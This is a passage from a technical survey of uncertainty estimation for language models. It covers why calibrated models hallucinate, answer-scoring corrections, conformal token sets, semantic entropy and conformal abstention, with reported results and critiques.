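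Kalai and Vempala instead group documents by the piece of information they contain. They call a model calibrated if, for every z, the pieces of information it produces with probability z have an average probability of z in naturally occurring text. This definition counts paraphrases as the same information, but it compares the model with how often people write something, not with whether it is true. If three-quarters of the texts that complete a sentence repeat a popular misconception, a perfect predictor of text gives the misconception a probability of 0.75.

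A calibrated model can produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, that nobody could work out from other facts. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, called the Good–Turing estimate, is a good estimate of the probability that the next fact drawn from the same source will be new. A calibrated model has to leave about that much probability for statements missing from its training data. Nothing in that data distinguishes the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The argument assumes that every unseen statement is about equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result as an approximate equality between a calibrated model's rate of falsehoods and the probability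 of the facts missing from its training data.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, m the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N the number of training examples. With probability at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

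error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures miscalibration at one cutoff. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all responses above the cutoff and the probability that those same responses have in the training distribution. For birthdays written in a fixed format, m is 364. If 20% of a billion training examples are singletons, the bound is about 19% minus δ. Allowing several wordings per fact could only be expected to make matters worse, according to Kalai and colleagues.

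The bound applies to base models. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" can avoid all errors, but it is not calibrated to text in this sense. Training a model to predict text pushes δ towards zero, just as it tends to calibrate base models on multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

A confidence threshold can still work. A base model that has never seen someone's birthday can be calibrated by spreading its guesses over the year, giving each date a probability of about 0.3%. It will usually be wrong if forced to name one, but any reasonable threshold makes it decline. Kalai and colleagues saw a similar spread when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. A misconception that appears often in the training data is harder to catch, because a model can predict text correctly and still give the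 misconception a high probability. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated over the meanings of their answers to open-ended questions, which suggests that the training text agreed closely with the truth on those questions.

### Dividing by the answer's probability without the question

Holtzman and colleagues propose a correction for multiple-choice questions whose options are phrases. They divide the probability of each option y after the question x by its probability after a short stock phrase that suits the task:

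score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | stock phrase)

Domain conditional pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability after the question and its probability after a stock phrase, which for CommonsenseQA is "? the answer is:". Suppose that "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the stock phrase, while "Puddle" has 0.01 and 0.001. The ratios are 200 and 10, so "Whirlpool bath" ranks higher by this measure even though "Puddle" is five times as probable after the question.

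By Bayes' rule, P(y | x)/P(y) equals P(x | y)/P(x). P(x) is the same for every option, so the ratio ranks the options by how probable each one makes the question. Every option is scored on that same question, so how common an option's own wording is no longer affects the ranking. In one example, the model has to say why a bar closed. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first about 55 times as probable if these are natural logarithms. When Holtzman and colleagues put the reason first and scored the words about the bar closing, the log-probability was about −12 for both reasons.

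They applied this reversal to all of COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, to test whether competition explains the low accuracy of raw probability. The evidence is weaker than they suggest. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, reversing the questions raised raw probability's accuracy for four models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the correction on the original questions reached 89.2%. So either the correction does something other than remove competition, or the reversed sentences are harder for another reason, such as being less natural.

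The correction was best or tied for best on 10 of 16 test sets for this largest model. The table gives its accuracy on five of them, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Test set | Raw probability | Length-normalized | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
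| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, which are probable even without the question. Dividing by that probability discards a useful clue. In HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues, many wrong options are odd sentences in themselves, and the division discards evidence of this too. Length normalization does best on HellaSwag, possibly because tokenizers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens may roughly indicate how improbable a phrase is in general.

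The correction's ratio can also exceed 1, so selective classification cannot use it as the probability that an answer is right. Turning the ratios into a probability distribution would require summing them over all possible strings, which Wiegreffe and colleagues say would take too much computation. A user could still rank answers by the ratio and certify a threshold by counting errors. But the ratio was designed for choosing among given options, and in free text it could give bizarre strings high scores because they almost never occur elsewhere.

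### When competition can change the choice

Wiegreffe and colleagues objected that higher accuracy does not show that a method has reduced competition. They measured the possible effect directly. Let M be the total probability of the listed options, provided that no option is the beginning of another. The remaining 1 − M is the most that other wordings of the options can hold. If ŷ is the most probable option and y₂ the runner-up, competition cannot change the choice when

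1 − M < P(ŷ | x) − P(y₂ | x)

In the paper's example, "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other answers. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" and its synonyms would be 0.45, still below 0.55. If "whirlpool bath" had 0.45 instead, the remainder would be 0.20, so "puddle" and its synonyms could total as much as 0.55 and the choice could change.

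The condition makes the choice of answer reliable, but not the confidence score. In the first case, the probability of the meaning "whirlpool bath" could be anywhere between 0.55 and 0.65, so a system with a threshold of 0.6 could not determine whether to answer.

They tested six models from 2020 to 2022 on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Whether the condition held depended largely on the format of the prompt. When the prompt did not list the answer options, the condition held for GPT-3's 175-billion-parameter base model on 0.5% of the MMLU questions with no solved examples and 4.6% with eight. When the prompt listed lettered options, it held on 88% with one solved example and 98% with eight.

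Accuracy did not follow the same pattern. It barely changed for the 175-billion-parameter model, and two smaller base models were most accurate when they put the least probability on the options. However, two stronger models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, needed the options in the prompt. Holtzman and colleagues' correction improved accuracy when the prompt omitted the options but generally reduced it for these two models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend lettered options without the correction for instruction-tuned models. That advice does not apply to free text, which has no options to show and where the condition almost never held.

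Wording still matters for larger and newer models. Janeiro and colleagues collected up to six wordings of each option and scored the option by its most probable wording. Compared with standard scoring, this reduced the differences between their models trained on the same facts from more than 2 percentage points to less than 1. They found similar effects of wording in open models with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters. When they used the best wording for only the correct option, the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter English model on ARC-Easy rose by about 8 points. Part of that rise is expected, because the correct option could have up to six wordings while the others had one. The full method allows the same number of wordings for every option.

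They chose the maximum to test whether a model can recognize a fact in any wording. The maximum is still too low as a measure of confidence. In the example with four wordings, the maximum is 0.35 and the sum is 0.90.

### Conformal sets of next tokens

Unlike a whole answer, a single token comes from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary, so conformal prediction applies to it directly. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) used it to examine nucleus sampling, a common way of generating text. Nucleus sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value p, such as 0.9, and draws the next token from that set. The name p suggests that the set contains the right token with probability p.

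To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues ran OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. At each position, they computed the adaptive prediction sets score of the token that came next in the text. They then sorted the positions by entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. They split the sorted positions into ten equal groups and calculated a separate threshold for each.

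The models were overconfident. The sets had to contain more than 90% of the model's probability to include the actual token 90% of the time. Overconfidence was worst at low entropy, where the model seemed most certain, and it grew moderately with model size.

Using the new thresholds to generate text made little difference. On MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text, the 350-million-parameter model scored 0.933 with the new thresholds and 0.920 with ordinary nucleus sampling. On BERTScore, another measure of similarity, it scored 0.840 with the new thresholds and 0.843 with nucleus sampling.

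The coverage guarantee was also in doubt because tokens from the same sentence depend on each other and on their order, so they are not exchangeable. Using only one token per sentence makes the calibration examples almost independent, and Ravfogel and colleagues got similar thresholds when they did this. However, a model writing an answer still has to apply the thresholds at every position in turn.

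*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) addresses this by recalibrating at every step.

1. Run the model on calibration text and store its internal state z_k at each position, together with the score s_k of the actual next token.
2. When generating, take the current state z and find the 100 most similar stored states.
3. Give each neighbour a weight that falls with its distance from z, w_k = exp(−‖z − z_k‖²/τ), where τ controls how quickly the weight falls.
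4. Divide each weight by 1 plus the sum of all the weights, and choose the smallest threshold at which the neighbours with scores no higher than the threshold have a total weight of at least 1 − α.

The guarantee becomes coverage of at least 1 − α − Σ w̃_k ε_k, where w̃_k is the weight after the division in step 4 and ε_k is the distance between the distributions that produced the stored example and the new one. Nobody can calculate ε_k in practice, so the user does not know how much coverage is lost. The weights also depend on the data, which violates an assumption of the original proof.

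Ulmer and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage on German-to-English translation with the 400-million-parameter M2M100 model, and on ordinary English text with the 350-million-parameter OPT model.

| Method | Translation: coverage | Translation: average share of vocabulary | English text: coverage | English text: average share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 92.1% | 48% | 89.1% | 5% |
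| Conformal nucleus sampling | 99.5% | 94% | 99.1% | 90% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.3% | 17% | 94.3% | 17% |

Setting thresholds by entropy group produced sets that contained nearly the whole vocabulary. The nearest-neighbour sets were much smaller but fell short of the coverage target in translation. On English text, ordinary nucleus sampling had the smallest sets and nearly reached 90% coverage. Its coverage was less even across set sizes, however, falling to 71% in the worst size group, compared with 80% for nearest neighbours. All these sets are large in practice, since 5% of a 50,000-token vocabulary is 2,500 tokens. The quality of the generated text was again about the same for all three methods.

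Smaller sets still mix doubts about wording with doubts about facts. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Kotla and Kotla (2025) reduced the average set size for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, from 847 tokens to 4.3 by excluding tokens that almost never occur and sharpening the probabilities. They chose the amount of sharpening on the calibration data, which weakens the formal guarantee. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the set contained "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". The last three can all begin a correct answer, whereas a set of four city names would be the same size but reflect doubt about the fact.

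### From tokens to whole answers

Exact 90% coverage for every token does not guarantee 90% coverage of whole answers. If each reference answer has twenty tokens, with a conformal set at each position, an answer is covered only when all twenty sets contain their tokens. If misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. It is 90% if all the misses occur in the same answers, and zero if they are spread over different answers as much as possible.

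A user who wants 90% coverage of the whole answer without assuming anything about how misses occur has to keep the sum of the error limits to 10%. Divided equally among twenty tokens, this is 0.5% each, so every step needs 99.5% coverage, which makes the sets even larger. *CoVeR* (2025) similarly splits the error rate for a whole sequence into a weighted sum of error rates at each step.

The sets would also combine into too many answers. Even five tokens at each of twenty positions give 5²⁰ possible sequences, or about 95 trillion.

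Coverage at each step also assumes that the earlier tokens come from the reference text. Ulmer and colleagues note that they could not measure coverage while the model generated freely, so they fed it the reference tokens one at a time. If a model instead starts its answer about Australia with "Sydney", the reference answer no longer supplies a correct next token, and the later sets contain words that plausibly follow "Sydney".

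## Measuring uncertainty over meanings

When asked the same question repeatedly, a language model usually gives the same answer if it has learned it, and its answers tend to vary if it hasn't. Semantic entropy is a confidence score based on this difference, and measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings, whatever their wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on more models and extended it to long answers.

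### The algorithm

The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p ln p. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and ln n when n outcomes are equally likely. Semantic entropy applies this formula to the probabilities of different meanings.

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
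4. Compute the entropy of these totals.

Step 3 estimates the sum over wordings from a sample. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94. Combining the first two answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because a vague answer follows from many precise ones. "A city in the southeast" follows from both "Canberra" and "Melbourne", so a one-way test could group it with either. The test also has to include the question, since "Paris" alone isn't a statement and entails nothing.

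Kuhn and colleagues tested for entailment with DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained for that task. Its results matched their judgments on 92.7% of answers from TriviaQA and 95.5% from CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. Their method compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, so ten answers need at most 45 comparisons.

Some companies do not give users token probabilities. A discrete version of the method works without them by taking each group's probability to be its share of the samples. The table shows the results for ten answers, all worded differently.

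| Meanings among ten answers | Entropy over strings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 2.30 | 0 |
| Nine and one | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| Five, three and two | 2.30 | 1.03 |
| All different | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The score applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, so a nine-to-one split gives 0.33 whether the system returns the common answer or the rare one. Farquhar and colleagues judged accuracy on a separate answer sampled with little randomness, which usually has the meaning the model produces most often.

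### Results on short answers

Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, Meta's family of base models, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Simply counting the groups gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained on average 1.9 meanings when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They tested six chat and instruction-tuned models from 2023: three sizes of LLaMA 2, two of Falcon, and Mistral 7B. The questions covered trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), Google searches (NQ-Open) and school arithmetic (SVAMP), with 400 test questions from each set. The models answered in full sentences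 without supporting passages. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to test entailment and GPT-4 to compare the answers with the reference answers.

| Score | Average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and question set |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings, length-normalized | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

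The discrete version performed about as well as the full one. Semantic entropy's average scores stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its deficit may be smaller on stronger models.

### Long biographies

A paragraph makes many claims, and a model that writes it twice may mention family the first time and profession the second. Comparing whole paragraphs, or even regenerated sentences, would count this as uncertainty about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested claims one at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The procedure was:

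1. A model splits the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim would answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, without seeing the claim.
4. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averages it over the six questions.

The 21 biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Checking them all this way requires generating 2,700 new answers. Because the answers were short, the researchers loosened the grouping rule so that two answers could be grouped if only one entailed the other, as long as neither contradicted the other. They also set the entropy to its maximum when more than half of the answers to a question contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

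Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either an adapted P(True) or directly asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. Once the system rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims, however, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). Farquhar and colleagues say the main source of errors was the question-writing step, which sometimes produced questions that missed the point of the claim. The test included only 45 false claims, all from one 2023 model, so it shows that the approach can work but gives only a rough idea of how well.

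### Errors that repeat

A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it in every sample, which gives a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation and do not claim to detect them.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common consistent errors are, counting an error as consistent if the model's preferred answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. In Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

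They then tested how well several scores separated each kind of error from right answers. The ranges below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Score | AUROC, consistent errors | AUROC, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
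| Classifier on the model's internal state | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal state | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Among the scores that need no training, semantic entropy did best on inconsistent errors and worst on consistent ones. A result below 0.5 on consistent errors is unsurprising, because these errors have an entropy of 0, and right answers can't have a lower entropy but many have a higher one. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probability could catch an error that a model repeats with low confidence. Tan and colleagues' figures show that this helps only a little. *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes using the model's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities, since the raw scores can still differ when all the samples agree.

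The most effective remedy for consistent errors was to use a second model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. Tan and colleagues passed the first model's answer through the second and trained a classifier on the second model's internal state. Unlike semantic entropy, this method requires answers labeled right or wrong. It also can't be expected to catch misconceptions that both models share.

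### Mistakes in grouping

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the question is when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Whether the two responses count as the same answer depends on how much precision the question requires.

The order of the samples can matter too. Suppose the entailment model classifies A and B as equivalent, and B and C as equivalent, but not A and C. If B comes first, all three join its group and the discrete entropy is 0. If A comes first, C forms its own group and the entropy is 0.64.

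*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no grouping with degrees of similarity. It puts the similarities between answers in a matrix, scales the matrix so that its diagonal sums to 1, and computes the entropy −Σ λ ln λ from its eigenvalues λ. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the year and the full date have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33. Treating the two answers as unrelated gives 0.69, and treating them as identical gives 0.

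Semantic entropy is a special case of this measure. Nikitin and colleagues report better results than semantic entropy across 60 combinations of models and tasks, with about the same amount of sampling. However, the score depends on how the user chooses to turn entailment judgments into similarities. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) also use graded similarity in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*. They found that semantic entropy becomes less effective as models write longer one-sentence answers, because it ignores how close the groups are to each other and how much the answers vary within a group.

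### The cost of sampling

Sampling five to ten answers takes about five to ten times as much computation as generating one, but using fewer samples makes the score less reliable. Even with ten samples, if one meaning has a probability of 0.9, all ten will have that meaning 35% of the time, and the estimated entropy will be 0 instead of 0.33. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) varies the number of samples by question, stopping when its estimate of the entropy is precise enough.

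In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid repeated sampling once the system is in use by training a linear classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Training requires ten sampled answers per question but no answer key. The trained classifier needs only one answer, and it can also predict before the model starts writing, with slightly lower accuracy.

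This classifier detected errors better than one trained directly on right and wrong answers when tested on kinds of questions it had not seen in training. The average gain in AUROC ranged from 2 to 11 percentage points across models and answer lengths. It did not perform as well as full sampling, so it suits systems where generating ten answers per question is impractical.

### Several right answers and ambiguous questions

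Like token probability, semantic entropy cannot distinguish a free choice among the eight primes below 20 from a guess among eight wrong answers. If the eight answers are equally likely, the entropy is 2.08 in both cases. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) makes this general objection to treating varied answers as a sign of error. Ambiguous questions can also lead to varied but correct answers. A model that knows who won both the men's and the women's final may give different names when asked "Who won the final?" repeatedly, each correct for one reading.

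Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Don't You Know?* with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one asked for any of several right answers, and one lacked the information needed to answer it. For the third, only a request for clarification counted as correct. They used GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The table gives a score that is 0 when a method rejects answers at random and 1 when it rejects wrong answers first.

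| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Correct responses had higher entropy when a question had several right answers, as expected. Responses to ambiguous questions often had lower entropy than ordinary wrong answers, because the models almost never asked for clarification and tended to settle on one reading. High entropy can therefore mean that the model does not know the answer, that the question has several right answers, or that the question is unclear, but an unclear question can also produce low entropy. Some later conformal methods try to separate ambiguity from ignorance.

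### Comparisons with token probability

On questions with one right answer, semantic entropy outperformed sequence probability by only 0.009 in Goloburda and colleagues' test, a much smaller margin than it had over string entropy in the 2024 experiments. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that semantic entropy performed worse than sequence probability on both TriviaQA and AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions.

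In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) found that semantic entropy had a large advantage on clinical questions. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B, its AUROC was 0.837, versus 0.686 for sequence probability and 0.661 for average token probability. But the questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers grouped answers by the option chosen, which removes most of the difficulty of comparing meanings. They also shuffled the options before each sample, so the entropy included the effect of option order, which a score from a single answer cannot measure.

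The 2026 results don't support a general rule that semantic entropy is better than token probability. Semantic entropy should help most when a model can phrase an answer in many ways and its errors vary between samples. If most of the remaining errors are consistent across samples, ten samples may provide little information beyond the probability of one answer.

### From a ranking to a threshold

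Kuhn and colleagues evaluated semantic entropy by AUROC because it doesn't give the probability that an answer is right, which a calibration test needs. An entropy of 0.33 might correspond to a 5% error rate on one set of questions and 30% on another. When Testoni and Calixto converted entropy into confidence, Llama-3.2-3B had the best AUROC of the models they compared in detail but was among the worst calibrated.

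Even the strictest threshold, which accepts only questions with an entropy of 0, may allow too many errors. Suppose all ten samples agree on 500 of 1,000 questions, and 40 of those 500 answers are wrong. The selective risk is then 8%, and no stricter threshold exists because all 500 questions have the same score. Finding the error rate at any threshold requires labeled questions.

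## Answering or abstaining with a limit on all errors

With labeled questions, a user can turn any confidence score into a rule for declining to answer, with a stated limit on errors. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) limit the overall error rate, the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. The user chooses a limit α, and the method looks for the lowest confidence threshold that meets it, because a lower threshold lets the system answer more questions.

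### The loss and the threshold

The system answers question x when its score g(x) is at least λ, and otherwise declines. The loss on a question is 1 if the system answers it wrongly and 0 otherwise, so the average loss over all questions is the overall error rate.

Raising the threshold λ can turn a wrong answer into an abstention, which lowers the loss on that question from 1 to 0, but it can't raise the loss on any question. The overall error rate therefore never rises as λ increases, whereas selective risk can.

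Conformal risk control, a generalization of conformal prediction by Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors, applies to any bounded loss of this kind. Let W(λ) be the number of wrong answers the system gives on n calibration questions at threshold λ. The rule takes the lowest λ for which

(W(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator counts the new question as an error. With 99 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, W(λ) + 1 can be at most 5, so the threshold may allow at most 4 wrong answers.

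To see why this works, we can compare the rule's threshold with a second one, the lowest at which the system gives at most 5 wrong answers on the 99 calibration questions and the new question combined. The rule's threshold is at least as high, because it allows at most 4 errors on the calibration questions and the new question can add only one. The second threshold doesn't depend on the order of the 100 questions. If they are exchangeable, the new question is equally likely to be any of them, so the probability that the system answers it wrongly at the second threshold is at most 5%. Moving up to the rule's threshold cannot raise that probability.

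With fewer than 19 calibration questions, 1/(n + 1) is above 5%, so the system has to decline every question even if the model makes no mistakes.

### Average and high-probability guarantees

The 5% limit applies to the error rate averaged over calibration sets. If the scores have no ties and the model makes enough mistakes, the true overall error rate at the chosen threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95. Its mean is 5% and its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give an error rate above 5%, and about 2.5% give one above 10%.

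The user can get a limit that holds for the threshold actually in use by requiring an upper confidence bound on the overall error rate to stay below α. With 99 questions and a permitted failure probability δ of 5%, the exact binomial bound allows only 1 wrong answer instead of 4. The overall error rate then averages 2%, and the system declines more questions. The user doesn't have to divide δ among the thresholds tried, because raising the threshold can't increase the overall error rate.

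Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also derive a high-probability guarantee from the limit on the average error rate alone. By Markov's inequality, the error rate reaches α/δ with a probability of at most δ, which is useless when both are 5%, since α/δ is then 100%. To improve on this, they split the calibration set into about ln(1/δ) parts, or three when δ is 5%. Each part gives a threshold whose error rate exceeds e × α with a probability of at most 1/e, where e is about 2.718. The user takes the highest threshold, whose error rate exceeds e × α only if all three do, which has a probability of at most 1/e³, or about 5%. When α is 5%, the resulting limit is 13.6%. For a limit of 5%, the user would have to set α to about 1.8%, and they left this variant out of their experiments because the system would decline to answer very often.

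### Counting matching answers

The rule works with any score, but a better score lets the system answer more questions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues propose the match count, which is the number of other sampled answers that are similar to a given answer. Like semantic entropy, it measures agreement among sampled answers, but each answer has its own match count. The system samples several answers and returns the one with the highest count.

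To judge how similar two answers are, they show a language model the question and both answers and ask for a rating from 0 to 10. Comparing every pair among eleven answers takes 55 such prompts. To use fewer prompts in their experiments, they compared ten random samples only with the answer the model writes when it always picks the most probable token.

The expected match count needs only one prompt, in which the model is given the ten samples and asked how many mean the same as the main answer. The score is the average of the possible replies, weighted by the model's probability for each. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to 8, 0.3 to 9 and 0.1 to 10, the score is 8.5. The score can take any value between 0 and 10, so the user can set the threshold more finely, but the method requires access to token probabilities.

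Both scores can be low when a question has many right answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues define correctness broadly enough that "London" and "Paris" are both right answers to a request to name a European capital. But the expected match count uses a prompt to check whether answers have the same meaning. If the ten samples named ten different capitals, the system would probably decline a question it could answer.

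### Results with Gemini Pro

They tested these scores with Gemini Pro, a 2023 model from Google, against a baseline that used the main answer's log probability. Normalizing for length did not improve the baseline. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, where most answers are short, and 4,000 from Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have gone somewhere, given where others saw that person during the day. A fifth of each set was used for testing.

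The table shows the results of conformal risk control with the largest calibration sets, which had 800 questions for TriviaQA and 3,200 for Temporal Sequences. The last column is the overall error rate divided by the answer rate.

| Questions and limit | Score | Answer rate | Overall error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 88.8% | 6.5% | 7% |
| | Expected match count | 88.3% | 8.2% | 9% |
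| | Log-probability | 78.1% | 8.4% | 11% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 59.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| | Expected match count | 66.9% | 3.5% | 5% |
| | Log-probability | 38.6% | 3.8% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Match count | 86.0% | 13.4% | 16% |
| | Expected match count | 88.5% | 14.2% | 16% |
| | Log-probability | 62.9% | 14.3% | 23% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 0% | – |
| | Expected match count | 34.7% | 7.1% | 20% |
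| | Log-probability | 45.6% | 6.2% | 14% |

Every overall error rate was below its limit. On Temporal Sequences, log-probability was clearly worse than the expected match count. At the 5% limit, the system answered 39% of questions using log-probability and 67% using the expected match count. With log-probability, 10% of the answers it gave were still wrong, compared with about 12% when it answered almost every question, so declining questions at random would have been nearly as good.

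Answer length is the likely reason. In one Temporal Sequences example, the reference answer is "1pm to 4pm", but Gemini Pro wrote nine sentences about where people had seen Jennifer during the day. The sequence probability of such an answer depends heavily on its length and phrasing. These differences need not affect the match count when the samples reach the same conclusion.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe the scores as performing similarly on TriviaQA, which is roughly fair over the two limits combined, but the answer rates differed a good deal at each limit. Log-probability allowed more answers at the 10% limit and far fewer at the 20% limit. At 10%, requiring all ten samples to agree evidently still left too many errors. Because the match count can't exceed ten, it could meet that limit only by declining every question.

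The TriviaQA results also show that a system can meet a limit on its overall error rate without making the answers it gives more accurate. When the system answered almost everything, about 20% of its answers were wrong. With the expected match count and a 10% limit, it answered about a third of the questions, and about 20% of those answers were still wrong. It met the limit by answering fewer questions, without selecting those it was more likely to get right. The test had only 200 questions, so these figures are imprecise.

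The correction for sample size matters most when the calibration set is small. With 20 calibration questions on Temporal Sequences and a 5% limit, choosing the lowest threshold with at most 5% observed errors gave average test error rates of 6.0% to 7.3%, depending on the score. With conformal risk control, the averages were 1.1% to 5.4%. The 5.4% is an average over ten random calibration sets and is within sampling error of the limit.

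They also report that the high-probability variants differed little from conformal risk control, apart from one with a much looser bound. The published figures don't fit the formulas, so they don't support this conclusion. With ten calibration questions and δ = 5%, the bound based on relative entropy is about 34% even if the model makes no mistakes. A system with a 10% limit should therefore decline every question. The reported system instead answered 99.6% of the Temporal Sequences questions and had an overall error rate of 12.3%.

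### Errors in the correctness rule

The correctness rule behind these error rates can itself make mistakes. Many evaluations use word overlap. Precision is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 100 TriviaQA answers that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked by hand, scoring by F1 with a threshold of 0.25 or by recall with a threshold of 0.5 produced no mistakes. On 100 Temporal Sequences answers, the same thresholds produced 45 mistakes with F1 and 13 with recall. F1 penalizes long answers. A 100-word response that contains each of the three words in "1pm to 4pm" once has a recall of 100% but a precision of 3%, so its F1 is about 0.06 and it counts as wrong. Recall avoids this problem but can accept a wrong answer that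 mentions the right times while listing who saw a person and where.

They therefore had Gemini Pro rate how similar each Temporal Sequences response was to the reference answer, and accepted responses rated 7 or higher. This rule misjudged 4 of the 100 checked answers.

The two kinds of mistake have different effects on the guarantee. If the rule rejects a right answer, the measured error rate is too high and the system declines more than it needs to. If it accepts a wrong answer, which is a false match, the measured error rate is too low and the limit may fail. Every wrong answer is either one that the rule marks wrong or a false match, so

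true error rate ≤ measured error rate + false-match rate

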